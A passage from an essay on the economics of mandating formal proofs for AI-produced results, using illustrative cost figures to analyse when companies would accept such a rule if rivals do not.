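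The remaining objection is that a competitor will have sold an unverified system by the time the verified one is ready. Proofs now cost about a dollar per theorem, so they are no longer a good reason to expect this. But writing and auditing a specification for a large system could still take long enough that the developer loses the market.

### If only some developers accept the rule

The inequality counts all the damage from an error, whoever suffers it. A company deciding whether to accept a proof requirement will count only the damage it expects to pay for. Call that share λ, and suppose its rivals skip the expert review too. With the earlier invented numbers, the company compares

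$350 + $50λ for formal output and $20 + $500λ for informal output.

Formal output is cheaper for the company only if λ, the share of the damage it pays for, is above about 73%. If it pays for half the damage, it saves $105 per result by leaving out the proof, although society loses $120. A company that accepts the rule anyway has to absorb the extra cost or raise its prices, while its rivals leave customers and third parties to pay for part of the damage.

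When a company publishes proofs in English, as OpenAI did with its October papers without Lean code, specialists and referees do most of the checking, and the company usually doesn't pay them. A company that published only formal proofs would spend its own money to save those readers' time, and competitors could import its definitions for free.

Both responses to the alignment tax apply here. Legal liability raises λ, and a rule that binds every seller, or a condition set by large buyers, removes the advantage of refusing. Lower costs shrink that advantage. If the proof costs $2 instead of $300 and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even λ falls from 73% to about 7%. Most of the remaining cost is then the $50 for checking the statement. A voluntary rule is therefore most likely to survive where many products share one specification, as in cryptography, because sellers can split the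 cost of checking it.
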